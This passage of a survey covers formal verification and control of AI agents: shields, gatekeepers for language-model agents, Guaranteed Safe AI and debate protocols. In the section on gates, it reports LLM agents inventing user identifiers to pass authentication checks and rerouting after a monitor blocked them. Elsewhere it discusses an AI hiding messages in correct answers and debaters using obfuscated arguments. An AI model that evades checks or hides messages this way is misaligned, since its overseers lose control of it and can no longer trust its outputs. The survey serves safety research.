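*Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version that approximates the curves and gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds. This version analysed a grid of rooms with 660 million states in 58 seconds, whereas the standard method ran out of memory on a similar grid with 110 million. The larger grid was made of copies of just 14 different components, which together have about 149,000 states.

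The doors in these grids worked in one direction. When the robot could go back through them, the standard method took 19 seconds on a grid with 850,000 states, and the compositional method did not finish in 15 minutes. A Pareto curve has one dimension for each exit, and rooms with more than three exits were hard for the program. Compositional value iteration first estimates the dangers beyond the doors, so it does not have to draw the full curve. It solved a two-way grid of the same size in 32 seconds, but the standard method took 15 seconds. On a one-way chain of rooms, one variant took 4 seconds for 1.1 million states and 8 seconds for 37 million. All these models are synthetic, though they imitate structures common in network protocols and high-level planning.

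Loops also magnify small errors. Suppose the analysis of a room shows that each visit ends in an accident with probability between 0.001 and 0.009, and that the robot returns with probability 0.99. The overall chance of an accident is then between 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, so an uncertainty of 0.008 about each visit becomes an uncertainty of 0.8 about the whole run.

*Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to liveness requirements that the agent keep returning to certain states with probability 1.

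### Checking a smaller model

An abstraction merges many states of the original system into one state of a smaller model. It may add behaviour, but it must never lose a dangerous run. In the simplest case, a verifier matches every original state with a state of the small model so that three conditions hold:

- Every initial state matches an initial state.
- Whenever the original system can step from s to s′, the small model can step from the match of s to the match of s′.
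- Every forbidden state matches a forbidden state.

The small model then simulates the original. Any run that leads to an accident in the original has a matching run in the small model, so if the small model is safe, the original is safe too. The original may be safe even when the small model is not, because the small model may contain runs that the original does not.

*Model Checking and Modular Verification* (Grumberg and Long, 1994) uses a relation of this kind to connect abstraction with compositional reasoning. The other components in a system can only restrict what a component does, so the component on its own is an abstraction of the whole system.

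Suppose the robot follows the careful policy in the forty-variable warehouse, where 37 of the variables describe irrelevant lights and labels. We keep only two variables, the robot's position and whether a worker is in the aisle. The small model has four states and allows a step whenever some setting of the missing variables would allow it. The robot can go from the dock into the empty aisle, because it would do so if the gate were locked. A worker can then walk in, because one could if the gate were open. The model checker reports an accident after two steps.

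This is a false alarm, because the accident requires the gate to be locked in one step and open in the next, and the robot never unlocks it. A verifier discovers this by trying to replay the accident in the full warehouse. The replay fails immediately because the gate is open at the start, so the robot locks it and stays at the dock. The small model produced the false alarm by merging states where the gate is open with states where it is locked, so the verifier adds the gate to the variables it keeps. The new model is the eight-state warehouse, in which the careful policy is safe, so the policy is also safe in the forty-variable warehouse.

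Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg and colleagues introduced this procedure, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), in 2000. It alternates between checking the small model and replaying any accident it finds on the original system. If the replay succeeds, the system is unsafe. If it fails, the step that failed indicates which merged states to separate. For a finite system the procedure always ends, but in the worst case it ends only after refinement has turned the small model back into the original. In *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou find assumptions in the same way, by refining a crude abstraction of a component.

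### Merging states without changing the probabilities

This form of simulation covers only which steps are possible. If the requirement limits the probability of an accident, the small model must also preserve probabilities.

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, divide the states of an MDP into blocks. The division is homogeneous if, for each action, all the states in a block have the same probability of moving to each of the other blocks. Theorists call this relation between states stochastic bisimulation. If a homogeneous division also keeps forbidden and permitted states in separate blocks, the verifier can treat each block as a single state without changing the highest or lowest possible probability of an accident.

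Suppose forty identical workers move independently in and out of the aisle. Describing the workers, the robot's position and the gate takes 42 binary variables, which gives 4.4 trillion states. But only the number of workers inside matters, not which ones. That number has 41 possible values, and the robot and the gate have two positions each, so 164 blocks are enough.

Dean and Givan's algorithm finds the coarsest suitable division. It could begin by separating states with no workers in the aisle from states with some. If the gate is locked and each worker leaves with probability 0.5, the aisle empties with probability 0.5 when it holds one worker and 0.25 when it holds two. The block of states with some workers is therefore not homogeneous, so the algorithm splits it and continues until no block needs splitting. It can describe blocks with formulas, so it does not have to list the states.

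The merging depends on exact symmetry. If each of the forty workers leaves with a slightly different probability, two groups of the same size will usually have different chances of leaving together. Almost every state may then need its own block.

### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

If the workers are only nearly identical, we can still merge them and track the error. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997) allows states to share a block if their probabilities of moving to each block differ by at most ε. The result is an interval MDP, also called a bounded-parameter MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

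A verifier can run value iteration on this model twice, once choosing the most dangerous probabilities within the ranges at every step and once the least dangerous. The true chance of an accident lies between the two results, so if the higher one is acceptable, the system is safe enough. A larger ε makes the model smaller and the bounds wider. Putting all states with at least one worker into a single block would make the bounds too wide to be useful. With forty workers and a locked gate, the chance that the aisle is empty one step later would range from about one in a trillion to 0.5.

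Small errors can add up over a long run. If the intervals leave the chance of landing in any group of blocks uncertain by at most δ, the bounds on the chance of an accident within k steps are at most kδ apart. A robot that takes one step per second takes 3,600 steps in an hour, so guaranteeing bounds within one in a million of each other over that hour requires a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Few states are similar enough to merge under that limit. The bounds are often closer than kδ, but this accumulation of error is why intervals suit estimates of everyday performance better than proofs about very rare accidents.

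Errors can also add up within a single step. Two states might differ by only 0.001 in their chance of moving to each of a thousand blocks, but by 0.5 in their chance of landing in one set of 500 blocks. Even-Dar and Mansour therefore recommend limiting the sum of the differences instead of the largest one (*Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, 2003).

### Why good abstractions are hard to find

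Even-Dar and Mansour also prove that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard even when the states are listed explicitly. Succinct descriptions raise the complexity. *The complexity of model aggregation* (2000), by Judy Goldsmith and Robert Sloan, shows that turning a succinct MDP into an interval MDP is coNPᴾᴾ-hard. Just testing whether a proposed division into blocks is homogeneous, exactly or to within ε, is coNPᴾᴾ-complete.

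This class, coNPᴾᴾ, contains the complements of the problems in NPᴾᴾ. A refutation of a proposed division names two states in the same block, an action, and a target block, such that the action's probability of leading to the target block differs too much between the two states. Confirming the difference means adding up the probabilities of exponentially many next states, which is a PP problem. Goldsmith and Sloan conclude that the approach is unlikely to be practical without further restrictions on the MDP or the permitted divisions.

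Such restrictions can help a great deal. In the warehouse with 37 irrelevant variables, a program can determine from the rules that nothing important depends on the lights or labels, and drop them. This is fast and always correct. An abstraction that ignores variables and allows every step they might permit is also sound by construction, so the only risk is false alarms.

A restricted search can miss a very small abstraction, though. In the earlier example, where every action flips two of the 40 switches, a model with just two states, "even number on" and "odd number on", proves the system safe. CEGAR would instead have to add all 40 switches one by one. If an abstraction ignores even one switch, flipping that switch together with another looks like flipping a single switch, and the model checker raises a false alarm.

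For other systems, no split is likely to help. In Bylander's Turing-machine construction, each square of the tape is a component with a few dozen states that interacts only with its neighbours, so the system already consists of small parts with narrow interfaces. But whether the machine accepts can depend on every visit its head makes to every square. An assumption about half of the tape may have to describe an exponentially long series of visits, and if short, easily found assumptions always existed, P would equal PSPACE. Small components are therefore not enough unless the facts that pass between them also have a short summary.

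### Which agents have usable interfaces

Compositional methods work best when designers decide in advance what each part may rely on. The gate lamp, for example, passes on a single bit, and one sentence describes how the robot must respond to it. The room-by-room methods suit the many robots that plan in a hierarchy of subtasks, each of which can end in only a few ways. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* notes that robotics researchers often assume such a hierarchy, but that finding one in an unstructured MDP remains an open problem. Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues think their diagrams suit sequences of tasks better than subsystems running in parallel.

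A neural network can be one component of such a design. Mertens and colleagues report that researchers have already applied assume-guarantee reasoning to autonomous systems that contain deep neural networks. Such a proof might assume that the network detects any worker within two metres with probability at least 0.999. Engineers can then verify the rest of the system without examining the network's internals, but they still have to show that the assumption is true.

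A single network trained to turn camera images into motor commands is much harder to divide. It can be split into layers, but thousands of numbers may pass from each layer to the next, and nobody designed those numbers to have a short summary. Bound propagation, an abstraction that carries ranges of values through a network, does not need such a summary, but its ranges can be too loose to prove anything useful. Agents that cooperate by exchanging free text pose a similar problem, because one agent might send another any message, and a safe assumption about its messages may therefore have to allow everything.

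A proof can still succeed without any assumption about the agent if the rest of the system enforces the requirement. In the warehouse, an interlock could disable "go" at the dock unless the lamp is green. Statement A would then be true of any robot, and a verifier would have to check only the gate controller's 2,000 combinations. The check would take the same amount of computation however capable the robot was, as long as the robot could affect the lamp, the gate, the interlock and the workers only in ways that the model includes.

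## The view that agents should be restricted to what can be checked

Some researchers want to control advanced AI the way an interlock controls the warehouse robot. They would leave the agent's inner workings unverified and put a small, verified gate between the agent and the world. Jilk's "deontological governor" was an early proposal of this kind. The theorems about checking arbitrary agents don't apply to it because only the gate is verified.

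Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go furthest, calling provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They propose hardware that checks a formal requirement before it allows a physical action. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesiser, the drones and the chips running the AI would each work only if given a proof of safety. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark also argued that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

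### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. In the warehouse, the world model is the set of rules for the robot, the worker and the gate, the specification forbids the robot and the worker from being in the aisle together, and the verifier is the model checker.

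Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a black-box simulator learned from data, a causal model that experts have audited, or a model proved to be a sound simplification of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete statement of what people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. The weakest part limits the guarantee, since even a correct proof about an inaccurate simulator shows little about the world.

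The scheme doesn't depend on how developers built the AI system, which can remain a black box if the verifier checks its outputs. A gate that checks outputs this way is often called a gatekeeper.

### How a shield works

A shield is a gate that blocks actions that cause harm immediately and actions that would leave the agent with no sure way to avoid harm later.

Suppose a robot moves around a floor of twelve squares. At each step it goes north, south, east or west, or waits. It must never fall into the chute at D2. A conveyor belt runs through B2 and C2 towards the chute. Whatever the robot tries to do on the belt, its wheels slip with probability 0.1, and the belt then carries it one square east. Its moves always work on the other squares.

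| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| 2 | floor | belt | belt | chute |
| 3 | floor | floor | floor | floor |

The designer first computes the squares from which the robot can still be sure of staying safe:

1. Start with every square except the chute, which leaves eleven.
2. Remove any square where every action might lead out of the set. C2 goes, because a slip there ends in the chute.
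3. Repeat until nothing changes. B2 goes next, because a slip there leads to C2. The following round removes nothing.

W₀ is the set of states that are not forbidden, and Wₖ₊₁ contains each state in Wₖ that has some action whose possible outcomes all lie in Wₖ.

Nine squares remain, and the shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are among them. It therefore blocks two moves into the chute and five onto the belt. The robot always has a permitted action, because a square without one would have been removed. A gate that blocked only moves into the chute would let the robot step onto C2, where no action is certain to be safe.

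The restriction can make a task slower or impossible. A robot carrying a parcel from C1 to C3 could cross the belt in two steps, but the shield makes it go round through A2, which takes six. If someone leaves a pallet on A2, the robot cannot make the delivery. The designer could relax the rule and allow a 1% risk per crossing. The robot could then cross at B2, where it falls into the chute only if its wheels slip twice in a row. But over a hundred such crossings it would have a 63% chance of falling at least once, so a risk limit has to cover the robot's whole working life.

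### Where the complexity goes

A state belongs to the safe set exactly when a safe policy exists from that state. Deciding whether such a policy exists is EXPTIME-hard for a succinct model, so computing a shield for the model is also EXPTIME-hard.

The hardness theorems therefore still apply to a shield, but designers have more control over the hard computation. They do it once, before deployment, for a model they chose. If it takes too long, they can simplify the model or change the building, for example by putting a rail around the belt. The computation doesn't depend on the agent, so it takes just as long for a simple agent as for a superhuman one.

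Designers also don't need the largest safe set. A smaller set will work if it contains no forbidden states and every state in it has an action that is certain to keep the agent inside the set. In the grid, the top row alone would work. If someone proposes such a set as a short formula, and the model has a short list of actions, checking it is a coNP problem, like checking an inductive invariant. With a smaller set, however, the shield blocks more harmless actions.

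Another option is to pair a powerful, unverified controller with a simple backup. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, describes a design in which the powerful controller runs only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. The gate that enforces this condition has to predict what the backup's fixed policy would do, which is PSPACE-complete in the worst case but may be very easy if the backup simply stops.

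Greater intelligence in an agent can make it harder to build a good enough world model, even though it doesn't affect the time needed to compute a shield. For example, a clever robot might persuade a worker to carry it across the belt, an action that the grid model doesn't include.

### Gates for language-model agents

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as "cancel this reservation". Software can intercept every call before it takes effect, so these agents are a natural test of restricting agents to what can be checked. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a system that translates rules about the order of calls into logic and prevents the model from generating a call that breaks them. The paper reports 100% conformance with the rules on several benchmarks.

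*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the agent starts. A language model drafts formal rules, and people check them against the written policy. For each task, the agent writes a plan in a restricted language, and the program verifier Dafny checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that none gets stuck. For example, one airline rule says that before cancelling a reservation, an agent must confirm that none of its flights has been flown. Dafny would reject a plan that confirms a reservation was booked within the last 24 hours and then cancels it without checking for flown flights. If the agent can't produce a fully verified plan after several attempts, it uses the best partly verified one. A monitor also checks every call, because the agent may depart from its plan.

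On 207 tasks with four language models, agents using Soteria never broke a formal rule, while the other methods achieved at most 93% conformance. This is expected because Soteria's monitor blocks every call that would break a written rule. The more informative result is that Soteria also completed between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points more tasks than the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark. Its plan gives a blocked agent a next step, so blocking calls need not make an agent less useful.

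Soteria's monitor can check one call at a time because its agents can usually just stop. Unlike the robot on the belt, an agent that stops will not go on to break a rule such as "don't cancel before checking". This no longer works if the agent is required to finish the task, because stopping early would break that requirement.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds a true shield. In its example, an employee's travel manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km and allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is left. MENTOR turns the manual into a game between the agent, which chooses tool calls, and the environment, which chooses their results. It solves the game once per manual to find the calls that break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable. During a task, it blocks those calls, suggests useful ones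 and doesn't let the agent finish until the booking has succeeded. Solving such games can take doubly exponential time in the length of the rules, but a manual is short compared with a description of the agent. On three benchmarks covering eight domains, small open models with the shield complied with the manuals better than proprietary models without it.

The weak point is the translation between language and logic. In MENTOR, language models translate the manual into formulas and label what happened in each task. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't prove the formulas capture every requirement. If a model misreads a tool's output, the shield will correctly apply the formulas to false information.

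Agents also look for ways around checks. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), models have invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and have found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one. General rules can also raise false alarms. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs through a temporal-logic monitor, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) notes that the monitor's generic rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of the harmless runs.

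### Does the model match the world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. An airline's database does what its software specifies, but bodies, crowds and economies have no such specification. Engineers verified properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they didn't prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

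Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can be cautious without being precise. If the model allows a worker to do anything physically possible, and the proof covers every case, nobody has to predict what the worker will do. This is the same idea as a sound abstraction, and it has the same drawback. Few actions near people will be provably safe if the model allows those people to do anything physically possible.

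Dickson and Ammann disagree about how far caution can replace detailed knowledge in biology. Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, leading researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Ammann answers that it would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a cautious gate. The test would still need trustworthy models of a huge number of protein interactions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds considers proofs of this kind about biology far beyond the state of the art. Ammann's test also misses the other route Dickson mentions, inserting a harmful sequence directly into human cells by gene editing.

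A much easier requirement is that a DNA synthesiser never make any pathogen on a fixed list. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this as an early application. This requirement needs little biology, but it does not protect against unlisted pathogens.

They also show how to allow for a model that may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that takes one step a second, with ε equal to one in a million, this bound is 92% after a day and 7.5% after thirty days. Ammann recommends continually comparing observations with the model and switching to the backup controller when they disagree. This helps if the disagreement appears before the harm. A capable agent that gains from errors in the model may seek them out, and then an ε estimated from ordinary operation would be too low.

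Dalrymple and colleagues argue that adequate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world well. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of one plan, whereas the verifier's model has to cover every plan. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

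In a reply to Dickson on LessWrong, Omohundro argues, much like Melo and colleagues, that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter objected that a program might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Ruling this out would require modeling every system the program might contact. Omohundro's approach would remove the bug by replacing the server with a verified one, but he expects a dangerous transition while older systems remain in use.

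### Requirements that nobody can state

Some requirements have no agreed formal statement, and "do not deceive" is one of the most important. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Checking this rule, or a rule against lying, would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, but an agent that optimises hard may satisfy the substitute and still violate the original requirement.

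One answer is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each component, an idea Dalrymple and colleagues take from Sanjit Seshia's work on verified AI. Nobody can formally define what it means for a car's camera system to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but it is much easier to require that the car not hit anyone. This works when the harm is a physical event that the world model includes. The harm in deception is a false belief in someone's mind, so a requirement that rules it out needs a model of that person.

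Gates can enforce some parts of honesty. One of Soteria's rules requires the amount of a refund to come from data the agent looked up, so the agent can't make up a figure. A similar rule could cover every number in a report, but an agent could still mislead people by choosing which true numbers to include.

Ammann accepts much of this objection. She thinks formal safety for chatbots looks intractable because natural language is too open, and she doesn't recommend the approach for problems that depend on the choices of individual people. She sees better prospects in electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and designers can say which states are unacceptable.

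### The cost of restriction

Yao presents a choice between limiting capability and accepting risk. Gumbau Mezquita calls shields and similar forms of containment "mandatory structural sacrifices", each of which gives up generality, speed or exactness. Neither argument establishes the size of the sacrifice. In the grid, the restriction adds four steps while A2 is clear and prevents the delivery when it isn't.

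Restricting very capable systems to what can be checked could rule out a lot of useful work. Ammann wants the gates that check an AI's outputs to handle systems that may be able to manipulate people, and such a system could hide a message in a correct answer. She proposes accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the sole correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of its own choosing. Few tasks have a single correct answer, though she would also allow a looser limit on how much the AI can choose. A commenter on Ammann's essay asks what share of economically valuable work would qualify, and how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology for the rest.

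The restriction would also limit self-improvement. Jilk notes that an agent allowed to build a successor would have to give it the same governor, so the successor would need the same kinds of inputs and outputs.

Developers will also compare a restricted system with unrestricted ones. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but thinks offering such tools in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Ammann replies that one world model and specification can serve many AI systems, which spreads the cost of developing them.

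The largest public attempt to test this is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a plan to fund specialised machine learning for this purpose because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes, because capable AI with dangerous uses was already becoming openly available.

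Ammann now directs the programme. Its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The agency moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI agents produce verified software and models. It has also given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

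These changes reflect the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of getting developers to accept gates, and they don't show that gates fail technically. According to the thesis, AI will do much more of the modelling and proving. People would then focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions, because a mistake in either would undermine even a correct proof.

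## The view that the agent should supply the proof

Finding a proof usually takes far more work than checking one. IC3 may need thousands of queries to find an inductive invariant, but a checker can confirm the result by considering single steps. Some researchers therefore want the agent to find the proof. The people who deploy the agent would then need only a trustworthy checker that rejects any program or plan without a valid proof.

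George Necula proposed this for ordinary software in 1997 under the name proof-carrying code. Whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier or know how the supplier found the proof. With the careful policy, for example, the supplier would send the invariant "whenever the robot is in the aisle, the gate is locked and no worker is inside".

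### Certificates that a state is unreachable

A plan is its own certificate, because a checker can carry out the steps and see whether they reach the goal. Showing that no plan exists requires a different kind of certificate. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) uses an inductive invariant with the goal states as the forbidden states. This invariant is a set of states that contains the initial state but no goal state, and no action leads out of it. Every task without a plan has such a certificate, because the set of all reachable states meets these conditions. A checker can verify the certificate in time polynomial in its length if it is in a suitable form, such as a decision diagram.

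Eriksson and colleagues changed an existing planner so that it wrote certificates. With one search heuristic and 30 minutes per task, the original planner showed that 212 of 702 tasks had no plan. The new version produced certificates for 136 of them, and a separate checker, given four hours for each, confirmed 123. With another heuristic, the figures were 223, 191 and 155. Checking was therefore feasible but sometimes took a lot of computation. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) extends the method to claims that no plan costs less than a given amount, using an invariant that covers both the state and the cost so far.

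The certificates can be very long, and no better format is likely to prevent this in every case. Suppose every unreachable forbidden state had a certificate of polynomial length that a checker could verify in polynomial time. Unreachability would then be in NP. But unreachability in a succinct world is PSPACE-complete, like reachability, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can swap its yes and no answers. Every problem in PSPACE therefore reduces to unreachability, so NP would equal PSPACE, which few theorists believe.

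This argument covers every kind of certificate, but only in the worst case. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, note that carefully designed certificates can be short for large classes of planning problems. But long certificates do occur in practice, and *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) mentions proofs for complex SAT problems that run to petabytes.

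### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

A verifier can do more if it asks questions that the prover can't predict. In an interactive proof, a verifier that runs in polynomial time and can use random numbers exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover can convince it of a false one except with very small probability. IP is the class of problems that have such proofs, and Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that IP = PSPACE.

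The proof builds on a method called sum-check. Suppose a system has three switches, and a state is forbidden if a is on and at least one of b and c is on. Three of the eight settings are forbidden. Writing 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the formula

f(a, b, c) = a × (b + c − bc)

equals 1 for forbidden settings and 0 for the others, so its sum over all eight settings is the number of forbidden ones. The formula also has a value when a is 5, although no switch can be in position 5, and the method depends on this. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime number, here 101.

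An honest prover claims that the sum is 3 and defends the claim as follows:

1. The prover adds up f over all settings of b and c, leaving a open, and sends the result, 3a. The verifier confirms that a = 0 and a = 1 give 0 + 3 = 3. It then picks a random value, say a = 5, for which the sum should be 15.
2. With a fixed at 5, the prover adds up f over c and sends 5b + 5. The verifier confirms that b = 0 and b = 1 give 5 + 10 = 15 and picks b = 7, which gives 40.
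3. The prover sends 35 − 30c. The verifier confirms that c = 0 and c = 1 give 35 + 5 = 40 and picks c = 2, which gives −25, or 76 as a remainder.
4. The verifier calculates f(5, 7, 2) itself, also gets 76, and accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 0, which would mean that no setting is forbidden. It can't send 3a in the first step, because 0 + 3 is not 0. It has to send a different linear expression, and two different linear expressions agree for at most one value of a. Unless the verifier picks that value, the prover must defend another false claim in the next step. The same is true in each later step. If the verifier never picks a value where the expressions agree, it detects the lie when it calculates the true value at the end. The prover escapes detection with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%. For a similar formula with 100 switches and a prime near 10¹⁸, the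 probability is about 10⁻¹⁶, and the verifier reads 100 short expressions instead of trying 2¹⁰⁰ settings.

Shamir's theorem extends this from counting to statements that alternate between "there is" and "for every". Such statements can describe a very long run by halving it repeatedly, as Bylander's search does: there is a halfway state such that, for each half of the run, the system gets from that half's first state to its last. With a prover's help, a fast verifier can therefore check any fixed policy in a succinct world with only a tiny chance of error, even if the run is exponentially long and no short certificate exists.

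Two provers who can't communicate can prove even more, because the verifier can check their answers against each other. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that exactly the problems in NEXP can be verified this way. These are the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of exponential length. NEXP contains EXPTIME, so two such provers could convince a fast verifier that a good enough policy exists, or that none does.

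However, the honest prover may need exponential time. Couillard and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable unless P equals PSPACE. If the prover were also fast, it and the verifier could together solve PSPACE-complete problems quickly. Interaction speeds up checking, but not the discovery that a system is safe.

Until recently, the provers in these protocols were slow even on easy problems, because they went through every possibility. Couillard and colleagues built a prover that uses decision diagrams, so it is fast when the diagrams are small. Proving the result adds a modest amount to the work of computing it, and the verifier's running time is negligible. The chance of error was at most 10⁻¹⁰ in their experiments, and running the verification twice lowers that bound to 10⁻²⁰. Problems that symbolic methods can solve can therefore also have checks that take very little computation.

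### Two agents that argue

Sum-check needs a formula, but many requirements for AI depend on human judgement, such as whether a contract treats both sides fairly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The agents take turns making short statements, and each tries to win.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether a controller causes an accident within 2⁴⁰ steps. The system is deterministic, and its state includes a variable that records whether an accident has occurred. Alice states the system's final state and its state at the halfway point. Bob says which half contains a mistake, and Alice then gives the state in the middle of that half. After 40 rounds of this, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check against the system's rules.

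Irving and colleagues proved that debates of polynomial length can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. In practice, they say, debate depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can establish. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents chose the pixels while arguing for different digits. Later experiments used human and language-model judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with two debaters when the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

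A debate needs very little of the judge's time if one debater writes out a whole calculation and the other points to one mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge then has to read only log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or about 43 bits for a trillion gates.

These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a version of debate in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. In one of their examples, an AI reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one study because it expects three quarters of people to find a serious flaw in it. If the other AI objects, the judge asks human raters that one question and compares their answers with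 the prediction.

The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the review, provided that small changes in the raters' probabilities have only a small effect on the conclusion. But even a constant number can be too large to be practical. If a change in the raters' probabilities can change the probability of the conclusion by at most the same amount, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million judgements to settle one objection, though constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary.

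### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can win by making an argument too hard to refute, a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes that neither she nor Bob knows. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A fast test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. But he can't tell which one without factoring the number, and there is no known fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right.

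*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task so that he only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong and in which direction. In the example, Bob gives each claim a probability of 0.9 and says that exactly one is false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can't reliably improve on his estimates, and she loses.

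The same strategy would defeat an honest Alice who argued in this way about a number that really was prime. She therefore needs a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of individual claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Bob may also need a lot of computation. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q claims, which is about 33,000 for five claims and over a billion for ten. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

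A newer protocol is simpler and has stronger guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most published papers in a field support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, so checking one of her cited papers at random reveals a misrepresentation with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If she cites only 50 of 99 papers, a single error would overturn her conclusion. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

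When each paper's reliability is itself open to debate, the chances of catching a lie at each level multiply. With three levels, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, and 300 debates catch it about 99% of the time. If each level has 99 subclaims, an exhaustive check would cover 970,299 items. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

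The table compares what the four main theorems about debate assume.

| Protocol | Judge | Honest debaters | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Polynomial time, always right | Unlimited computing power | Any question in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Right, or right on average across raters | Polynomial time; can predict human judgements | Questions with an argument that people could check in full, given enough time |
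| Prover-estimator debate | Right about the final subclaim | Alice knows the answer to every subclaim; Bob needs more computation than Alice | Questions with a stable argument, on average over many questions |
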